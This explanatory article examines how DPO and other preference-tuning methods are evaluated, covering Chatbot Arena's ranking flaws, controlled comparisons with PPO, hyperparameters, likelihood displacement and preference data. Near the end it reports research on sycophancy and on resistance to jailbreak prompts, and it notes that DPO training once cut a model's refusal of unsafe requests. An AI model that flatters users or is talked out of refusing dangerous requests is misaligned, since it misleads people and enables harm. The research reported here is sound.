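Meta's offence was to advertise one model with another's score, not to optimize for human preference, which all preference tuning tries to do. The episode is fairly good evidence that tuning a model for voters can move it a long way up the ranking, since two versions of the same model finished 30 places apart. But nobody can credit DPO or any other method with that difference without knowing how Meta trained the experimental version.

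### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues began investigating Arena before the Maverick episode. Several of them work at Cohere, a company that develops language models, and some had submitted Cohere's models to the site. They suspected that Arena was showing one of these models to users less often than competing models. In November 2024 they asked the organizers about this and learned that some developers were privately testing many versions of their models. They then studied records of 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

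Private versions appear on the site under code names. Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who made them. They attributed a model to a company if it consistently named that company. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before Llama 4, or 43 including Arena's separate ranking for vision models. They found 10 from Google and none from academic groups. The counts are approximate because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Meta's figure also comes from an unusually busy period for the company.

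Singh and colleagues called this an undisclosed policy that let a few preferred developers choose which scores to publish. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies any favouritism. LMArena said that it had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as there was room for, and that larger companies submitted more because they made more models. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

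Singh and colleagues state that Cohere had never tested a private variant before they submitted some for their study, so those nine variants do not show that Cohere already knew about the option. In the same reply, LMArena promised that future rules would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants. That suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear, so some developers may not have tested variants because they did not know they could.

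### How much the best of many attempts gains

Selective reporting, or publishing only the best of several results, can raise a score through luck alone, as can choosing the best of many merges. Suppose a developer submits ten identical copies of a model, and each copy's score has a standard error of 10 points, which is roughly what a model has after 1,200 votes. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring copy would score about 15 points too high on average.

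The last column of the table below uses the precision of Claude Fable 5.1's score after 2,906 votes, when the interval was ±11 and the standard error was therefore about 5.6.

| Identical variants tested | Expected excess, standard error 10 | Expected excess, standard error 5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 9 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 11 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 13 points |

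LMArena estimates this effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 13 in the table. It was responding to a claim that the gain was more than 100 points. In the May 2025 version of their paper, Singh and colleagues describe a simulation in which testing 20 variants adds about 50 points, although one of their summaries still gives about 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena objects that the simulation draws scores from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers chose arbitrarily, so its result is not evidence about Arena itself.

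The objection is fair, but LMArena's figure is about what one would expect if the variants were equally good and their scores differed only by luck. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Luck alone would not produce that much spread after a few thousand votes, but real differences between variants might.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the site. First they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organizers they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was noise, and complained that the paper had left the intervals out. The May 2025 version includes them, at about ±21 points for each copy. LMArena was right that the gap was noise, but a developer who published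 only the higher score would still have gained from it.

They then submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce with intervals this wide, so the difference may well be real, but one pair is not enough to tell how much variants usually differ.

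If the final score combines votes from before and after release, a lucky excess shrinks as new votes come in. An excess of 11 points after 3,000 private votes falls to about 7 points after another 2,000 votes and to about 1 after another 27,000. A real advantage with voters remains, and LMArena sees nothing wrong with that because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

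That is reasonable for somebody choosing a chatbot, but it does not help anyone judge a training method. A company that tries 27 combinations of data and settings and releases the favourite will probably outrank a company that used the same method once. Even LMArena's 11 points could matter in a ranking where the top ten models are within 15 points of each other.

### Unequal access to users' prompts

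Arena also gives developers data. When a company serves its own model through an API, Arena sends it every prompt that users write to that model. According to Singh and colleagues, a developer whose model ran on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving its model under the rules at the time.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Part of the reason was that the site showed some models more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for the small company Reka was 3.3%. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to give users a better experience.

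LMArena also disputed the figure of 8.8% for open models because that figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma. LMArena's own count was 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. The May 2025 version of the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights, and lists open-weight models separately. Together the two groups make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

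More data is an advantage partly because prompts recur. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates from 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere received from Arena cut the number of prompts by about 20% on average. Of the December 2024 prompts, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. Arena's questions are therefore less new than they seem, and a developer with many past prompts can prepare for some future ones.

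To estimate how much the data helps, Singh and colleagues ran SFT on the same 7-billion-parameter base model three times, changing only the mix of training data. They measured each resulting model's win rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
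| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. LMArena replied that this does not show a 112% gain on Arena, because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 questions scored by a judge model, not human voters. That is correct, and the gain with real voters could be much smaller, given how differently judged benchmarks can rank the same models. The experiment also cannot separate the benefit of seeing Arena's questions from the benefit of seeing the answers that came with them.

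All three models had the same base, training method and number of training steps, and none had preference tuning. Changing only the data took the model from losing three-quarters of its comparisons to winning half of them. When a model trained with DPO ranks highly, the cause may therefore be its data rather than DPO.

### Scores of retired models

Singh and colleagues found that by April 2025 Chatbot Arena had almost entirely stopped showing users 205 of the 243 models on its leaderboard, without telling the models' developers. These included about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. The site's code listed only 47 models as retired. LMArena did not dispute the count in its reply and promised to mark retired models clearly. It has kept a public list of them since June 2025.

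A retired model's score is based on old questions, while the questions users ask keep changing. For example, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a model's strength stays the same, so if A beats B and B beats C, A should also beat C. This inference can fail if A and B were compared mainly on English questions, and B and C mainly on Russian ones.

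Singh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation of four models and two kinds of task. Users mostly ask for the first kind of task in the first 1,000 battles and gradually move to the second kind in the next 1,000. When all four models took part throughout, the regression ranked them correctly. When one model was retired halfway through, the ranking of all four changed. Because the researchers chose win rates that differed sharply between the tasks, the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking but doesn't measure how much it distorted Arena's.

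Chatbot Arena has retired most models of the same kind as the open DPO models of late 2023. The difference between one of their old scores and a recent model's score reflects both progress in training and two years of change in what users ask.

### Fake votes and small changes in the data

Voting is anonymous and open to everyone, so people can try to cheat. Singh and colleagues did not investigate this themselves, but they cite studies which found that attackers could shift rankings cheaply by working out which model had written an answer and always voting for or against it. To guard against this, the site tests for bots, limits votes from one internet address and uses software to look for suspicious voting patterns.

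A ranking can be fragile even when votes are honest. Statisticians have shown that removing a very small share of votes, chosen for being the most influential, can change which model comes first.

The September 2026 ranking shows why this is possible. Claude Fable 5 led by two points and had 27,189 votes. If a model with that many votes wins about half its battles, removing roughly 160 of its wins (0.6% of its votes) would lower its score by two points. Adding about the same number of fake votes in its favour would raise its score by two points. Losing 160 votes at random would hardly matter, because wins and losses would disappear in nearly equal numbers. A gap of 100 points would take thousands of votes to close, so fragility is mostly a problem for claims about which model is first.

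### From university project to company

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. It has since become a business whose customers include the developers it ranks. Investors put $100 million into the company in May 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). That September it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that analyses a model's performance using feedback from the site's users. The company renamed itself Arena in January 2026.

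Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's annualized revenue reached $100 million by June 2026. AI developers and other businesses pay based on usage, so this revenue is not guaranteed to recur. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the company raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, nearly double the January figure. It announced a ranking of models' alignment at the same time.

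This is an obvious conflict of interest, but there is no evidence that Arena has changed a score for a paying customer. The unequal treatment that Singh and colleagues describe came before the paid service, so payments for that service cannot have caused it. Arena also has a commercial reason to be fair, because developers would have little use for a ranking that nobody trusted. The greater risk may be that Arena favors large customers in decisions that don't alter any votes, such as how many variants they may test or how often users see their models. Arena has published its ranking code, and outsiders can rerun the regression on the votes it releases, but they cannot check the votes it keeps private.

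Arena has tightened its rules since 2025. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer that wants an early score at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be tested again. Scores based on votes from before a model's release are preliminary until enough new votes come in.

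These rules address what happened with Maverick but do much less about selective reporting. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every variant and suggested a limit of three private variants at a time. Arena still lets developers test several variants, limited only by its capacity, and reports the results to them privately.

### Why a rank seldom isolates a training method

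Arena ranks finished products, so a score reflects the base model, its data, every stage of its training and how the developer runs it. The September ranking shows how much the way a model is run can matter. Claude Opus 4.6 scored seven points higher at its "high" setting than without it, and Opus 4.7 scored eight points higher. Each gap is about half the distance between first place and tenth. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) also allowed developers to choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model.

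Arena also seldom has scores for a model both before and after DPO, the comparison that made the Zephyr and Tülu 2 releases informative. Developers have little reason to submit an SFT model, since it is unfinished and would probably rank lower.

Arena could still host a proper experiment without needing many votes. Suppose DPO improves a model by 50 points, meaning users prefer the DPO version 57% of the time. If users compared the two versions directly, about 400 decided votes would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. But Arena requires at least one public model in every battle, so two unreleased versions can only be compared through their results against other models. That would take roughly 750 votes for each version, which is still fewer than the 1,000 Arena collects before it lists any model. Detecting a 15-point difference would take about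 eleven times as many votes.

The developer would have to decide in advance which two versions to compare, give both the same system prompt and publish the result whichever won. Reporting the scores with and without style control would also help show whether DPO had mainly made the answers longer. Singh and colleagues showed with two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that a developer can submit such a pair, but they chose those versions for their strengths on different benchmarks, not to test a training method.

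## Controlled comparisons of DPO with other methods

Two models on a public leaderboard almost never differ in training method alone. Since 2024, several research groups have therefore trained their own models for comparison, starting each run from the same model and scoring the results with the same tests. These experiments are the best evidence on whether DPO equals or beats PPO. But each method works best with different settings, so a team that searches harder for one method's settings can unintentionally bias the comparison in that method's favor.

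### DPO against PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) write in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that the most successful chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO, while DPO models often had the best results on academic benchmarks. They compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming to find out whether academic groups were running PPO badly.

The dialogue experiment used Llama-2-7B models trained on HH-RLHF, a set of 170,000 human comparisons from Anthropic. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

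The safety comparison used SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and safety. Both methods started from a Llama model trained with SFT on general instructions. After PPO, 99.5% of the model's answers were safe, compared with 55.4% after DPO. Much of this gap came from the data. DPO reached 95.8% when the model first went through SFT on the dataset's safe answers and the pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe were then dropped. Its answers were still less helpful than PPO's, scoring −2.86 against 1.69 on the dataset's own scoring model.

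The gap was widest in programming. This table gives the share of problems that Code Llama 34B solved. The model had five attempts per problem on APPS and ten submissions per problem, picked from 1,000 samples, on CodeContests.

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO, fixed pairs | – | – | 0.0% |
| DPO, fresh pairs | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
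| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

The DPO model that scored zero wrote meaningless fragments of code, which looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of DPO. PPO could also fail badly. With a small batch and ordinary settings, the PPO model solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as the SFT model. Xu and colleagues raised this to 44.4% by rescaling the advantages (how far each answer's reward exceeded the critic's estimate), using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model toward the model being trained.

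They put this effort into PPO's settings, while for DPO they mostly varied the data. Their experiments therefore show that a well-tuned PPO can beat DPO, but not that it usually does. PPO also didn't always improve on SFT. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, it solved slightly fewer APPS problems than SFT at every difficulty level.

The Tülu team ran its own comparison in 2024 and found a much smaller gap. According to Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, switching from DPO to PPO on the same data added 1.2 points to the overall score. Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model for a 13-billion-parameter chat model then raised some scores but not others. The resulting models did well on length-controlled AlpacaEval, but the newsletter calls them "extremely yappy" and cites them as an example of why nobody should trust that benchmark blindly.

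A larger study reached the opposite ranking. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), by a mostly Google team, gave 17 algorithms the same computing budget and tried three values for each of three settings per algorithm. The team completed over 3,500 runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data. DPO and its variant IPO finished in the top group, while PPO did not. The top group also included two simpler kinds of reinforcement learning and a method that imitates the best of several sampled answers.

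The equal budget did not make the comparison entirely fair. Spangher and colleagues did not vary the settings, such as batch size, that fixed PPO's poor performance in Xu and colleagues' experiments. DPO may not have reached its best either, since its best learning rate was the lowest in the planned range on all three tasks. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, was right only about 70% of the time and saw 200 prompts per algorithm, too few to distinguish algorithms that performed similarly. This version of DPO also collected new preferences throughout training, unlike the one used for Zephyr and Tülu 2.

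### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

The stored answers that DPO trains on usually come from other models. The model being trained may never write anything like them, in which case it learns little about its own mistakes. Some of PPO's advantage could therefore come from training on answers the model generates during training, rather than from the algorithm itself.

Xu and colleagues tested an iterative version of DPO. They generated new answers with the SFT model, used a reward model to pick the better ones, trained with DPO, and repeated the process with the latest model. On SafeRLHF, the share of safe answers rose from 71.8% with stored pairs to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, about the same as PPO. On the dialogue data, scored with a separate reward model, DPO got 0.611 with stored pairs and 0.678 with fresh ones, while PPO got 0.718. Fresh pairs therefore closed about three-fifths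 of the gap.

Iterative DPO also used a reward model instead of the dataset's raters to label the pairs, and it involved more training. Some of the gain may come from either change. Its answers on SafeRLHF were still far less helpful than PPO's, and it still did worse than SFT on programming problems.

These results explain much of the disagreement between the studies. DPO did clearly worse than PPO when trained on stored pairs, but with fresh pairs the two were nearly equal in dialogue. Dialogue was also one of the tasks where Spangher and colleagues' online DPO did well. But the DPO models that climbed the leaderboards in 2023 had been trained on stored pairs.

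Fresh answers may help less when only the rejected ones are fresh. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai et al., 2025) analysed a simplified case in which the chosen answers stay fixed while the model keeps generating new rejected ones, and showed that DPO then does essentially the same thing as SFT on the chosen answers. This can't be true of DPO in general, because SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers lowered Zephyr's scores, while DPO on stored pairs raised them.

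### What IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO change

Researchers have published dozens of variants of DPO and claimed that most of them beat the original. To compare them, let $m$ be the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss for one pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. This loss keeps shrinking as $m$ grows but never reaches zero, so its gradient always pushes $m$ higher.

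IPO sets a target instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, and a gap of 8 costs as much as a gap of 2.

SimPO removes the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length $|y|$, so that a long answer has no built-in advantage or handicap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big).$$

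The constant $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen answer should win.

KTO keeps the reference model but replaces preference pairs with a good or bad label for each answer, such as a user's thumbs up or down. ORPO drops the reference model and adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss, so SFT and preference training happen in one stage.

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared DPO with 19 variants, running each method five times with the same code, data and Qwen 2.5 model. Qu and colleagues compared many of the same methods on chat while testing their own variant. The table combines results from both papers, showing length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy on GSM8K maths problems.

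| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen3-8B | GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.2% | 17.2% | 49.8% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 8.6% | 14.9% | 52.4% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 16.9% | 17.2% | 50.5% | 80.2% |
| ORPO | 6.4% | 9.4% | 53.9% | – |
| SimPO | 19.7% | 16.8% | 38.2% | 85.8% |

No variant beats DPO in every column. ORPO has the best score in one column and the worst in two others, and SimPO ranks last on one test with the smaller model but first with the larger one. With a newer judge, the published models for all of these methods scored below their SFT starting points on Arena-Hard.

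Li concludes that changing the loss shifts scores by only about one point and that people can safely use plain DPO. The advice may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Scores typically varied by about two points between runs of the same method, and Li set a strict significance threshold to account for the 19 comparisons. With five runs each, a variant would have needed a lead of nearly six points to pass. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was therefore not significant, but that doesn't rule out a real advantage. At 7 billion parameters, the four methods in the DPO family differed by as much as 5.6 points.

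SimPO's poor result on the small model may also come from its settings. Li ran each variant at default values, which for SimPO were $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. With these values, the chosen answer's average log-probability per token must be 5 higher than the rejected answer's to clear the margin, which makes each token about 148 times as likely on average. Hardly any pair of sensible answers could differ by that much. *ξ-DPO* (2026) focuses largely on why SimPO's two settings are so hard to choose, and replaces them with one that can be computed from the data.

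GSM8K is a doubtful basis for the ranking. Qwen models may have memorised old maths questions, and Li's main scores count an answer only if it has the expected format. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO led SFT by 9.4 points under this rule. Under a second rule that accepts other formats, SimPO lost 4.9 points and SFT gained 3.9, which cut the lead to about 0.6. Five methods that had differed by 19.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters were within 0.54 points of each other on a harder maths test. Much of the preference methods' effect was apparently on how models laid out their answers.

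Spangher and colleagues come closest to testing the variants with equal tuning. Their top group included DPO and IPO but not KTO, and they did not test SimPO or ORPO. On the narrower task of writing Amazon reviews in a user's style, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports no consistent gain over DPO from IPO, KTO, ORPO or a fourth variant. No variant has yet shown a reliable advantage over DPO, although SimPO and ORPO still need to be tested fairly.

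### How much the settings matter

The largest study of DPO's own settings suggests why equal tuning is so important. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five sizes of Qwen3 and three Llama models with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the best and worst combinations were 295 points apart on a scale like Chatbot Arena's, with a judge model in place of voters. The best DPO model scored 176 points above the SFT model, so the worst DPO model scored below it.

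A team that runs two methods once each can easily blame a method for a poor result that came from bad settings. Borrowing settings from other work is also risky, because Mahadik and colleagues found that the best ones changed with model size and preference data, sometimes sharply between neighbouring sizes. The Tülu team had reused Zephyr's settings on a model ten times as large and got a good result, but other settings might have done better.

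The DPO loss on held-out pairs is little help in choosing training settings. Settings picked for the lowest loss ranked 0.62 on average on chat benchmarks, where 0 is the best and 1 the worst. Zephyr's results had already suggested this, since its chat scores rose while its loss got worse. Chat benchmarks agreed with each other much better than with the loss, and two different judges ranked the settings almost identically for every model except the smallest. One judge's quirks are therefore less likely to explain the ranking, though two judges can share a bias.

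Najafi and Fyshe also report that $\beta$ has large effects. They tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5 on models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, and found DPO and SimPO more sensitive to $\beta$ than their own method. The share of held-out pairs that a model ranks correctly, another common measure, was highest at 0.01 every time, while Zephyr had used 0.1.

### Why preferred answers become less likely

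Some of DPO's erratic results may come from the side effect seen in Zephyr, where training made the preferred answers less likely. The model card for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, a relative of Zephyr, records this step by step. It gives an "implicit reward" for preferred and rejected answers, which is $\beta$ times the answer's log-ratio, so it is negative if the answer has become less likely.

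| Training step | Reward, chosen | Reward, rejected | Log-probability, chosen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −245.6 | 0.679 |
| 200 | −0.23 | −0.50 | −273.2 | 0.615 |
| 500 | −0.72 | −1.24 | −322.3 | 0.568 |
| Final | −0.86 | −1.53 | −336.2 | 0.547 |

These figures come from pairs outside the training set. By the end of training, the gap between the rewards for chosen and rejected answers had grown to 0.66, and the loss had fallen well below its starting value of 0.69. However, both types of answer had become less likely, the rejected ones more so.

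The rewards look small because $\beta$ was only 0.01, as one can work out from the rows. A reward of −0.86 means that log-probability fell by 86. In a 300-token answer, that makes each token about 25% less likely on average. A repost of Zephyr's card, Hugging Face's *zephyr 7b beta 5.0bpw exl2*, lists rewards of −4.52 and −8.32. Zephyr's $\beta$ was 0.1, so the reward of −4.52 means a fall of 45, about half as large, even though the reward is more negative.

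A little geometry explains how this can happen. Let $g_w$ be the change in the weights that would most quickly raise the chosen answer's log-probability, and $g_l$ the same for the rejected answer. A small DPO step moves the weights in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so the chosen answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$g_w \cdot (g_w - g_l) = \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l.$$

If the two answers are similar, their gradients point in similar directions, and the second term can exceed the first. For example, if $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$, the step is $(-1, -1)$, which lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 1 and the rejected answer's by 3. The gap widens by 2 and the loss falls, but the model becomes less likely to write either answer.

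Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the effect likelihood displacement. They derived a similarity score of nearly the same form from the model's internal representations of the two answers, and found that it identifies the pairs that cause the most displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also attributes the fall to similarity between the answers, and confirms that the fall extends to test data.

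Whether displacement does harm depends on which answers gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they taught Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but much of it went to other spellings such as "yes". When they taught the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

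The same thing happened in a realistic case, when DPO was used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety test dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the preference pairs with the most similar answers prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

Xu and colleagues constructed an extreme theoretical example. In it, a reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third answer none, and the only training pair prefers the first answer to the second. A model that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, although it mostly writes the third answer, which nobody rated. PPO's penalty rules this out because it applies to whatever the model writes. Their DPO model that wrote meaningless code may be a real instance of this problem, but they didn't measure which outputs had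 gained probability.

Displacement does not necessarily make a chat model worse. Zephyr's scores rose despite it, probably because the probability moved to other answers that GPT-4 rated highly. But its developers could not have known this from the loss.

### How much the preference data matters

If similar pairs can ruin a DPO run, choosing better pairs should help, and comparisons of datasets support this. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on five public datasets with identical training settings. They started from SFT versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and evaluated each model on 14 tests, 12 of them from Hugging Face's two leaderboards.

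| Preference data | Llama, all tests | Qwen, all tests | Llama, TruthfulQA | Llama, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.09 | 56.55 | 46.84 | 54.95 |
| Tülu 3's pairs | 53.96 | 59.56 | 56.78 | 57.93 |
| ORPO dataset | 52.09 | 58.52 | 52.26 | 56.91 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 | 50.26 | 56.91 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 | 47.43 | 54.52 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 | 56.15 | 45.05 |

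The choice of dataset changed Llama's average score by up to 3.8 points, about three times as much as the Tülu team gained by switching from DPO to PPO. This ratio is rough because the two figures come from different tests, but the Tülu team's work also suggests that the data matters more than the choice between DPO and PPO. They compared 14 preference datasets and got the best results with varied, machine-written data that had separate ratings for several qualities of each answer.

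Identical settings don't guarantee a fair comparison of datasets, since Mahadik and colleagues found that the best settings depend on the data. The datasets also differ in size, and HelpSteer's small size probably hurt its results.

In the last row, Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programming examples, raised Llama's TruthfulQA score by 9.3 points, almost as much as Tülu 3's general-purpose pairs did. It also lowered Llama's ARC score by 9.9 points. Qwen's TruthfulQA score rose by only 0.5 points. A DPO model can evidently gain many points on TruthfulQA without training on any examples about truth and falsehood, which is a reason to distrust such gains even when no test questions have leaked.

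Studies disagree about which property of the pairs matters most. Pan and colleagues found that better chosen answers consistently improved DPO, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Their theory gives a reason. If the chosen answers to a prompt come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

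$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

DPO raises the probability of answers that are more common among the chosen responses than the rejected ones. Changing how often various bad answers appear among the rejected responses hardly affects the probability of good answers. The Tülu team, by contrast, found that correctly identifying the better answer in each pair mattered more than how good the answers were.

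Notus fits neither account easily, unless the chosen answers that Argilla replaced were about as good as the new ones.

Another of Pan and colleagues' theorems holds that DPO cannot change the probability of a good answer that never appears in the data. In real networks that probability can change, as Razin and colleagues' experiment with "No" and "Never" shows, because all answers share the same weights. The theorem is still useful because DPO has no direct way to promote an answer missing from the data.

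Many labels are also questionable. Djuhera and colleagues scored the pairs with a separate reward model, which agreed with only 70–80% of the choices in four of the five datasets. The reward model makes mistakes too, so some of the disputed labels may be correct. But when the team kept only pairs that passed checks on both the prompt and the reward, their mix beat Tülu 3's data on key benchmarks with 30% fewer pairs.

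### How developers use DPO now

Open recipes such as Tülu 3's combine DPO with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the output, such as whether a maths answer is right or code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning can use the result of that check directly. For qualities a program can't check, such as whether an explanation is clear, developers use preference pairs, which DPO trains on.

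Li's experiments give some support to this division of labour. At 1.5 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with a form of GRPO, which scores several answers to each question and compares each score with the average, reached 58.0% on GSM8K, against 49.1% for DPO. It took about six times as long as SFT. At 0.5 billion parameters it did slightly worse than DPO, and on the harder maths test it had no real advantage over DPO or SFT. Li did not run it on the larger models, where the results would be most useful to developers.

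Widespread use of DPO suggests that people with money at stake have confidence in it, but their choices are not very independent. The Allen Institute for AI made both Tülu 2 and Olmo 3, and Hugging Face made both Zephyr and SmolLM 3, so the best-documented recent users of DPO are the two organisations whose earlier releases made it well known. Companies with closed models mostly keep their preference data secret, and outsiders can't count them as evidence for or against DPO.

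Developers also tend to judge DPO by the same kinds of scores that made it popular. Mahadik and colleagues write that published recipes, including those for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, often use a fixed set of capability tests to choose DPO's settings. Zephyr's team had used MT-Bench. The choice of test affects the resulting model. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the learning rate that did best on fixed tests was five times the one that did best on chat benchmarks. Djuhera and colleagues likewise compared preference datasets mainly on the Open LLM Leaderboard's tests. A dataset or setting chosen this way will naturally do well on similar tests later.

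Adoption is better evidence that DPO is reliable and takes little enough compute to keep in a production recipe than that it greatly improves the final model. A team that had to abandon run after run would notice, regardless of its leaderboard scores. To measure how much DPO still adds, a developer would have to train the final model with and without that stage, tune each version separately and publish both.

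## Whether high-ranked models were safer or more honest

A controlled experiment can show that DPO raises a score, but whether the model became better aligned depends on what the score measures. InstructGPT's developers wanted a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful model does what the user wants. An honest one doesn't mislead the user about the world, what it knows or what it has done. A harmless one refuses dangerous requests and avoids doing damage itself. These aims can conflict. For example, if a user asks for a convincing phishing email, the most helpful reply could also help the user harm someone.

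### What Zephyr's developers meant by alignment

Tunstall and colleagues aimed for "intent alignment", meaning answers that match what users want, and chose MT-Bench and AlpacaEval because both are meant to measure it. They did not address safety, partly because synthetic training data for it is harder to put together.

According to Hugging Face's model card for Zephyr, removing the "in-built alignment" of the training datasets raised the model's MT-Bench score and made it more helpful, but also made it likely to produce problematic text when asked to. MT-Bench could not detect this loss of safety because its questions cover tasks such as writing, maths and coding and include no dangerous requests.

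Some of what the team removed, such as disclaimers about having no personal experiences, was annoying and had not made the model safer. Some of the gain in helpfulness may therefore have come without any loss of safety, but the card gives no figures for the model's behavior before and after the change.

### Chat scores and general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether tests that people treat as safety tests measure anything besides general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, in a table $B$ with one row per model and one column per test. After putting every column on the same scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests, $PC_1$, along which the models differed most. Model $i$'s general ability is its score on that combination:

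$$\text{Capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i.$$

They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and computed the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 100% for identical rankings, 0% for unrelated ones and −100% for opposite ones. They scored every test so that higher means safer.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
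|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgments | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Prefers true answers to common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 grades the answers highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer the answers | 62.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Commits fewer ethical violations in text-based games | −53.0% |
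| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's opinions less | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Knows less that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

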